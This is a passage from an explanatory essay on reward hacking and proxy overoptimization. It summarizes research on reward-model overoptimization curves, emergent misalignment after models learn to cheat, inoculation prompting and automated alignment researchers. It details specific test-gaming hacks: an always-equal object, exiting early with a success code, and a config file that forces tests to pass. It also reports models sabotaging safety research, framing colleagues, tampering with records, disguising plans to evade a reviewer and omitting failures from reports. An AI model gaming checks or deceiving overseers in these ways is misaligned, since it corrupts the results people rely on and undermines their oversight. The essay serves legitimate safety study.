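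The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. One policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. Another cleans only the attic, 60 percent of the time, which earns 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. The second policy earns more proxy reward but is worth less than half as much to the owner.

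Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any stochastic policy (one that can choose actions at random), a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The reason is that average reward is linear. It equals

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later occasions counting for less. If we picture each policy as a point on a map with these frequencies as its coordinates, each reward function is a flat slope over the map. When two slopes tilt in different directions, there is always a step that goes up one and down the other. Looking only at policies that already score well doesn't help, since that part of the map still has room for such a step. A finite list of policies may not contain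 the point where the step would land, and for any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, some useful unhackable proxy exists.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is strict. It treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disaster. It also counts pairs of policies in which the agent would never find the better one, as when a robot learning to wash dishes fails to discover how to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". The theorem applies to finite environments and shows that almost every proxy could mislead somewhere, but not how much harm would result or whether training would lead to it.

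### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) found conditions under which harm is certain. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes and keeps increasing the proxy's value toward the highest achievable level.

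They illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, because users have limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total value of 17.6. As the system moves resources toward revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 10 to 14.1.

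In this calculation the loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that total value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and states far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the second condition requires the feasible states worth at least $u$ to form a compact set for every $u$. It holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing benefits as it grows.

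The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy and that the robot never stops optimizing. If the robot can leave the omitted attributes as they are, a suitable proxy brings only improvements. People can also keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also still be able to intervene, which the agents in July made harder by tampering with records of their actions.

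In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine idealized training that guarantees an agent's values pass some test of closeness to human values. They identify conditions under which an agent could pass this test and still be certain to cause a catastrophe as its power to optimize grows without limit. They therefore recommend designs that limit optimization itself, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among fairly good options instead of taking the best one.

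### A measured curve

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimization increases. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and use its scores as the proxy. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on answer pairs labeled by this model and used them as proxies.

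The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-$n$ selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. The researchers measured how far this shifts the model's answers from their original distribution with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the true reward followed the curve

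$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of $d$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly further selection erodes it. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
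| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

True reward peaks when the model chooses the best of about 148 answers. At 24 million answers, true reward is no higher than it would be without selection. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The last row is far beyond anything they tested.

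They attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which suggests they made fewer mistakes of this kind.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. It moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so equal KL divergence under different methods does not mean equally strong optimization. Many developers subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to try to prevent overoptimization, but in these experiments the penalty did little more than stopping training early would have.

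The study leaves out two kinds of error. The large reward model only imitated human judgment, so the curve doesn't include the difference between what people chose and what they wanted. The language models, from the GPT-3 family, were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could do that. In July, agents spent days trying to fool an imagined scorer, which suggests that this warning now applies.

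### When true reward keeps rising

The downturn is not inevitable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where the proxy score $U$ is true value $V$ plus an error $X$. They prove that true value rises without limit as developers relax the KL penalty if the error is independent of true value, both have light tails (extreme values are extremely rare), and true value has no upper limit. Error alone is very unlikely to produce an enormous score, so high-scoring answers also tend to be good.

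When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, huge errors are more common, and a policy can raise its average score by occasionally giving an answer that the proxy greatly overrates. Suppose the original model gives an answer overrated by 1,000 points once in a million attempts. A policy that gives it once in a thousand attempts raises its average score by about 1 point, at a KL divergence of only about 0.006. If the model can also find an answer overrated by a million points, originally once in a trillion attempts, giving it once in a million also raises the average by about 1 point, but at a KL divergence of about 0.00001. A KL penalty would therefore hardly discourage this. In the limit, the policy can have an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the original model. "Catastrophic" here means losing all the benefit of training, which is much milder than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's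 result.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. A score with an upper limit also can't have heavy tails. Unit tests have such a limit, yet coding agents still game them. A genuine repair and a program that recognizes the test inputs both pass every test, so the result depends on which is easier to find, not on the tails of the distribution.

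The amount of human feedback also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons between answers and keeps the KL divergence below $K$, the average improvement $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

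where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In this model, comparisons reveal nothing about answers that were not compared. Once an optimizer has found the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant ones, further searching cannot help.

This puts a ceiling on the improvement, but true reward may fall well below it if the optimizer keeps exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting $K$ grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of feedback. The relationship closely fitted the results of their tests, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Ignoring $p$ and the other constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 25 percent.

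Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so greater capability helped in this respect.

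### Sudden drops in true reward

All these studies test what happens when developers optimize harder against a learned score. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, instead made the agents more capable. They used the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and blood sugar control in diabetes, and wrote nine flawed proxies for them. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and others measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area. The researchers then enlarged the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

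With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. One traffic proxy rewarded high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Small networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks beyond a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway moved faster, but the people in the stopped car were stuck.

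Measurements on the smaller networks would not have predicted this, because the larger ones had adopted a different strategy. Most of the falls in true reward happened even though it was positively correlated with the proxy, but none happened in the most closely correlated pairs.

The other four proxies did no such harm as networks grew. In Riverraid, for example, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and usually earned more of the true reward, points in the game. But some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start.

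Gao and colleagues' results are also evidence against a simple rule that more capable agents exploit a flawed proxy more. They compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but it did not exploit the proxy more, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the contrast with the traffic simulation makes sense. The larger networks there had discovered a new way to score highly, and greater capability is most dangerous when it makes such strategies possible.

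### Fewer hacks on the same test

Pan and colleagues kept the flawed proxy fixed when they enlarged a network, whereas AI companies also change how they train and grade their models between generations. OpenAI, for example, credits better behavior in GPT-6 Astra to changes in everything from its first training data to the grading of its reinforcement learning. Comparing generations therefore shows the combined effect of stronger models and better objectives, so even if hacking falls, the old objective may still be just as dangerous to optimize.

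Even a falling rate of hacking can be misleading. Let $s$ be the probability that a model finds an honest solution to a task, and $r$ the probability that it cheats if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{hacking rate} = (1-s)\,r.$$

Suppose an older and a newer model both cheat on 40 percent of the tasks they can't solve honestly ($r$ = 40 percent). If the older model solves half the tasks in a test honestly, it cheats on 20 percent of all the tasks. If the newer model solves 90 percent honestly, it cheats on only 4 percent. On a harder test, where the newer model can solve only 30 percent honestly, it cheats on 28 percent.

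Impossible tasks avoid this problem. No model can solve them honestly, so $s$ is zero and the hacking rate equals $r$. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations, gives results for two Claude models from early 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5. One test used impossible coding problems, and the other used impossible tasks in programs the model operated through a graphical interface.

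| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Graphical interface, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Graphical interface, instruction against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in all four comparisons, and the instruction against hacking reduced its cheating on both tests. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the graphical tasks when given the same instruction. A year earlier, similar instructions had made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3. On these tests at least, a more capable model was less persistent in pursuing the score. According to the summary, Mythos Preview also sometimes invented input data or retried failed actions hundreds of times, but showed no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

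Some of these differences may be due to chance. The coding percentages would fit 40 attempts in each condition, which would make the drop from 45 to 37.5 percent a difference of three attempts. Anthropic (2025) also corrected the results of a similar test, Claude Code Impossible Tasks, in its report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so a comparison based on the original version would be wrong. Once a company uses such a test to decide whether a model is ready, the test becomes a target too, and training may then reduce cheating more on tasks that resemble the test than on other tasks.

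OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. It based this assessment on a new set of alignment tests, and also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex. The new tests can be used to compare these two models, but not to extend a trend measured with older tests. Staying within scope is also a broader requirement than not gaming a score, because an agent could solve its task correctly while using a password it should not have.

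### Harder tasks and more harmful hacks

Hacking on a fixed test may fall while hacking in actual use rises, because people give better models harder work. METR found that agents had cheated in 16 percent of apparently successful runs on its hardest tasks, but that figure covers models from only one period. To find a trend, evaluators would need to test each generation of models on tasks equally difficult for it and check how much of that work the models could do without cheating.

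Each hack can also do more harm when the model is more capable. The boat that circled in its lagoon gave OpenAI a misleading benchmark score. A model that can break into other companies' computers may do serious damage on the rare occasions when it takes a forbidden shortcut. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has planned to release that meets the company's threshold for "critical" cybersecurity capability, which includes finding and exploiting previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face but is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did take part.

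Total harm depends on all of these quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{number of tasks} \times \text{hacking rate} \times \text{average harm per hack}.$$

Suppose a new model cheats on 10 percent of the tasks in a fixed test, down from 20 percent for the old model. In actual use it gets harder tasks and cheats on 15 percent of them, and each hack does ten times as much damage as one of the old model's. Over 1,000 tasks, the old model would cause 200 units of harm and the new one 1,500, although the published test would show a clear improvement.

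Safeguards can reduce the harm from a flawed objective. Fortune reports that OpenAI is isolating its environments more thoroughly so that agents cannot escape into other companies' systems. If that works, agents may take forbidden shortcuts as often as before but do much less damage.

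## Whether learned cheating spreads and whether training can remove it

Isolating an agent limits the damage its shortcuts can do, but it doesn't change what the agent learned from taking them. Hägele and colleagues separate badly chosen training goals ($\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$) from goals that nobody trained ($\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$), and that separation holds only if cheating stays confined to the tasks where the model learned it. If an agent learned to game unit tests and then also started to sabotage its supervisors, which no test ever rewarded, $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ on one task would have produced $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ on others. Misspecified goals would then matter even more than Hägele and colleagues argue, but partly because they cause the untrained goals that were considered less worrying.

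Learned cheating can spread to similar forms of cheating or to less related behavior. EleutherAI found spread between different ways of cheating on programming tests. It trained models on some exploits and then checked whether they used others. OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS models exploited the unfamiliar loopholes more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

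Bad behavior spreads much further in emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Insecure code can hurt people, so a model might associate it with malice. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on examples of cheating on harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. According to *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, these models also fantasized about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions.

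In both cases, the models imitated examples that someone else had written. They don't show whether a model that discovers cheating on its own, because cheating is rewarded, would change in the same way.

### Anthropic's experiment

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production training and made sure the model knew about some hacks beforehand. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the two ways the Anthropic researchers did this. In one version, the instructions for each task described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that discussed the hacks, such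 as invented news articles and blog posts, and the tasks gave no hints.

There were three hacks, which Golechha and colleagues list:

- The program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds.
- The program quits before the tests check anything, and reports the exit code that means success.
- The program adds a configuration file that changes the result of each test to "passed".

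None of these hacks requires solving the problem, and none has any obvious use outside a programming test. But *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that misaligned behavior increased when hacking began, and treats the timing as a sign of a broad change in the model, not just a new skill. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* gives sabotage of safety research and an expressed desire for world domination as examples of the model's behavior. The documents alone had not produced this behavior, and misalignment scores rose only after reinforcement learning had rewarded the hacks.

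The researchers then tried ordinary safety training, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. It reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70 percent of the original effect remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. If a model had misbehaved in 20 percent of agent tests before safety training, it could still misbehave in 14 percent afterwards, and a developer who only chatted with it would not see the problem.

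### A replication with open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because the model and the training tasks are private. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, all of them public. They took difficult problems from programming contests, made the tests vulnerable to the same three hacks and rewarded programs that passed. They generated about 70,000 documents for the version that uses them. They also trained control models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled.

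In the version with hints, every model learned to hack under most settings, even though the instructions said not to. In the version with documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models failed to. Golechha and colleagues then gave the models six misalignment tests adapted from Anthropic's. These are the results for the Olmo models trained on documents, with two training runs for each model:

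| Model and run | Average over six tests | Monitor Disruption test | Frame Colleague test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The highest average, from the first Olmo 7B run, comes mostly from one test, Frame Colleague. The run averaged only about 2.4 percent on the other five. The increase over the control was clear for Olmo 32B but less so for Olmo 7B, because the 7B control model had also drifted slightly toward misalignment. In another version that combined documents with hints, GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack but its misalignment score went down, so a model can learn to cheat habitually without becoming worse in other ways.

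The two runs of Olmo 7B differed only in their random seed, yet one misbehaved in 65 percent of attempts on the Frame Colleague test and the other in 39 percent. Error-incoherence doesn't measure this variation between runs, because it compares attempts by a single trained model.

Golechha and colleagues also found that training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Anthropic's model had shown no such rise. Some of the misbehavior in the replication may therefore come from these documents and not from rewards for cheating. The replication also used a stricter judge, which ignored gibberish and confused answers, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the original's.

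Together the two studies show that rewarded cheating can spread to unrelated misbehavior, though how far depends heavily on the model, the training run and the test. The more realistic training setup produced the strongest results, but outsiders can't inspect it.

### What sort of character cheats

Language models first learn by predicting huge amounts of human writing, which requires the ability to imitate many kinds of character. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. According to Anthropic's "persona selection model", training the assistant to cheat on code also changes the kind of character the model portrays. People who cheat in the texts it learned from tend to have other faults, so the assistant can take on those faults too.

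One can write this as an inference. Let $C$ be an act of cheating, $M$ a malicious character and $H$ an honest and helpful one. Then

$$\frac{P(M\mid C)}{P(H\mid C)} = \frac{P(C\mid M)}{P(C\mid H)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 99 percent probability on the helpful character and 1 percent on the malicious one. The helpful character would cheat 1 percent of the time, and the malicious one 50 percent of the time. A single act of cheating raises the probability of the malicious character to about 34 percent, and a second independent one raises it to about 96 percent. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the formula shows why a trivial hack could have large effects. The size of the effect depends on how much more likely the malicious character is than the helpful one to cheat in that way.

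Direct evidence supports part of this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared models' internal activity before and after such training and found patterns that correspond to misaligned characters, including a toxic one. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning on reasoning models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the spread disappeared in Anthropic's experiment when the researchers used documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behavior. In the formula, such documents would raise $P(C\mid H)$, since a decent character might now cheat on a test too.

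Other findings don't fit a single malicious character very well. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that different narrow training sets produce different variants of the persona. Models trained on risky financial advice or bad medical advice behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others behaved harmfully without describing themselves as misaligned, so asking a model about its character is an unreliable way to check for misalignment.

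*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. When the model answered the same question repeatedly in the same character, its answers varied more after the training. If that is right, some emergent misalignment would appear as variance, and researchers running an experiment like that of Hägele and colleagues could mistake the effects of a badly chosen reward for unreliability.

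*RL creates split personas* offers a third account, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever character gets the most reward in a given context. An environment that rewards cheating teaches the model that hacking is acceptable in general and also teaches it where hacking is rewarded. Further training can cancel the general lesson while leaving the specific one intact. This would explain why a normally well-behaved model sometimes hacks outrageously, and why safety training in chats did so little to improve the behavior of Anthropic's model as an agent. Owain Evans, a co-author of *Conditional misalignment*, has a related view. According to Qureshi's summary, he thinks reward hacking may come from a motive to maximize reward that the model has not fully integrated into its assistant character.

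The explanations imply different behavior from a coding agent that has learned to game its tests. If it has become a generally malicious character, it should misbehave in many settings, and ordinary audits should have a fair chance of detecting this. If it has learned a separate character for gameable tasks, it may be helpful and well behaved everywhere else. Anthropic's model looked more like the first case before safety training and more like the second afterward.

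### Repairing the tests

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the hack. A developer can check programs against hidden tests, prevent them from touching the test files and remove tasks that have no honest solution. These measures change the proxy objective itself. In the replication, control models that had the same training with the hacks disabled were generally less misaligned than the models that had learned to hack, which gives some idea of the remedy's value.

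Production training uses far more tasks than anyone can check, so some loopholes will remain among many sound tasks. Dubiński and colleagues studied a similar mixture, although their models learned by imitating examples rather than by reinforcement. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data. When asked to answer in a format that resembled the code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0 percent of the time, and a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code still did so 22.3 percent of the time.

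Researchers use the term conditional misalignment for misaligned behavior that appears only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. In one test, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model responded normally to a person bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a person bored on a fishing trip.

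If gameable tests affect a model the way insecure code does, removing three-quarters of them could bring much less than three-quarters of the benefit of removing them all, and the remaining harm would appear in the contexts that resemble the tests the developer missed. The comparison may not hold, because a reward hack is milder than deliberate sabotage of a program, and reinforcement learning may spread or contain the habit differently.

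Training on good behavior afterwards has a similar weakness, because it can remove most of the problem but leave a remainder that is easy to miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o entirely on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Misaligned answers almost vanished on standard questions. With the code-like format they were about ten times as common, although still rare at 0.41 percent. Penalizing the visible signs of cheating can also teach a model to hide them.

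When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found that a kind of biased reasoning had decreased from one production model to the next. It suggests that updated training environments caused the decrease, but calls this a hypothesis and couldn't identify a single root cause. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. It has since added a test that can't be solved within the rules, much like the broken tasks that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

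### Giving permission to cheat

When a loophole takes too much work to find or close, developers can change what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompt that allows or even requests the cheat, and remove it when people use the model. The model can then cheat in training without learning to cheat against its user's wishes. A helpful character who has been told to hack would hack about as often as a malicious one. If both would do so 90 percent of the time, the probability of the malicious character in the formula above stays at 1 percent however often the model cheats.

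*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this reduces cheating itself. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on solutions to simple Python problems, all of which passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. Ordinary training taught the model to do the same. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the model hacked less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more than it had before training, although none of the training solutions were honest. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

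Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much worse, so a difference between training and use can't explain the whole result. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that attributes part of the effect to having any fixed prompt during training. The same method reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

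Choosing the instruction is partly guesswork. Instructions that made the untrained model misbehave more tended to protect it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. The fifth was an exception because that model didn't follow instructions in the first place. In the flattery experiment, telling the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user were right removed much of the benefit. Protection also seemed to weaken with longer training, and two of six models became more willing to misbehave on request.

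Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning to later work, which has given mixed results:

- MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has since used it in training Claude. If a model would otherwise misbehave in 20 percent of tests, that leaves 2 to 5 percent.
- *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles with a loophole. They used it almost every time while the added instruction was present, and hardly ever once the researchers removed it.
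- Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions with Olmo 7B, ranging from requests to hack to warnings against it. The model learned to hack with all of them, and the highest misalignment on two tests came from inoculated models. They consider the results unclear, and the settings they used for this comparison tend to produce little misalignment anyway.
- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* summarizes another study as finding "only partial protection" against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

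Anthropic's figure measures how far cheating spreads into other misbehavior, while *Countdown-Code* measures cheating itself. A developer could prevent that spread and still ship a coding agent that fakes its repairs.

An instruction that permits a behavior during training can also trigger it later. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that would normally lead it to call itself Hitler in 31 percent of answers. When they trained with an inoculating instruction about adopting unexpected characters, most of the models almost never did so. When the researchers put that instruction back, the rate was close to 100 percent. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the behavior in some models. A developer therefore couldn't be sure of avoiding such triggers just by leaving the original instruction out of the finished product.

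Anthropic's training is probably safer than this example because its model learned from its own attempts, made while it could see the permission, and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues imitated each feature separately. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, it gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time with the permission present, compared with 21.6 percent when the trivia answers came from another model. Including written reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training data lowered its rate to 3.1 percent, from 18.4 percent in an earlier experiment without reasoning. These experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, so they can't show how many triggers remain in a model like Claude.

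Inoculation requires developers to know what they are inoculating against. They can describe a hack they have seen, but telling the model "you may quit before the tests run" would not necessarily protect it against learning to forge a screenshot. A broader permission, such as "you may cheat", covers more hacks but looks more like instructions real users might give by accident.

### Letting AI look for the fix

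Another way to remove a known fault is to try many kinds of training and keep what works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to do this for ten failures, including deception, flattery, obeying disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings.

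The score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For benchmark $b$,

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.91 has closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the ordinary average would be 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent couldn't score well by improving only some benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from optimizing a single benchmark did not carry over elsewhere.

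The agents never saw the test questions, and another AI read their code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behavior in nearly all of the simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent. The comparison was uneven because people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while each agent result was the best of about 150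 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that the agents are better researchers. A fairer reading is that running hundreds of experiments can produce a better method than carefully choosing one idea without testing it.

The study's definition of success leaves out several things that matter for learned cheating. The reward-hacking experiment measured a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters on benchmarks, and didn't start with an agent that had been rewarded for hacks for months. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement lasts through later reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is when a production model would meet new loopholes. If the account of split characters is right, that later training could teach the model to cheat again only on those tasks. The check for lost ability covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and a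 method failed it only if the decline was statistically clear.

In one experiment closer to production, an agent based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 percent in simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and both scores cover only the ten failures that the agent was told to fix.

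A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery". Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a winning method. They warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones might tamper with the scoring or choose only their luckiest runs.

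### When nobody can check the repair

All these remedies work best when someone can recognize the cheating, which is much harder in a research report than in code. A developer can improve the report's grader, but it will still be only a proxy for the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that any grader has to reduce what people value to something much simpler, such as one number or a verdict of right or wrong.

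Extending the earlier example of false reports shows how cheating can continue after the developer improves the grader. An honest report still earns 0.6 and a misleading one earns 1 if the grader believes it, but the model can now mislead in two ways, by inventing a result or by leaving out a failed experiment. The original grader catches each 10 percent of the time, so both earn 0.9 on average. The developer then teaches the grader to catch 90 percent of invented results. Inventing a result now earns 0.1 on average, but leaving out a failure still earns 0.9. Training would therefore reward the model for leaving out failures instead of inventing results. Because the developer measures only invented results, the cheating would seem to have almost disappeared.

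Inoculation has the same problem, because someone has to know about an omission to permit it. The automated researchers also need a benchmark that counts omissions, and companies can patch only the faults they can see. Greenblatt likewise expected apparent-success-seeking to last longest in work where experts disagree.

The problem is most serious when the hard-to-check work is itself safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes failing to find a way to align the next system, which developers would at least notice, from producing a convincing solution with an undetected error. The second can happen even if no AI attempts sabotage. Many pieces of work may contain the same kind of mistake, and both human and AI reviewers may miss it, so each new result increases everyone's confidence in a false conclusion. Averaging over more agents wouldn't help, because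 averaging leaves a shared bias unchanged.

Chen and colleagues restrict their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they expect slower progress on other failures. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour. A fault that appears only after an agent has worked for several days would allow far fewer attempts, while improvements in capability would still be easy to measure.

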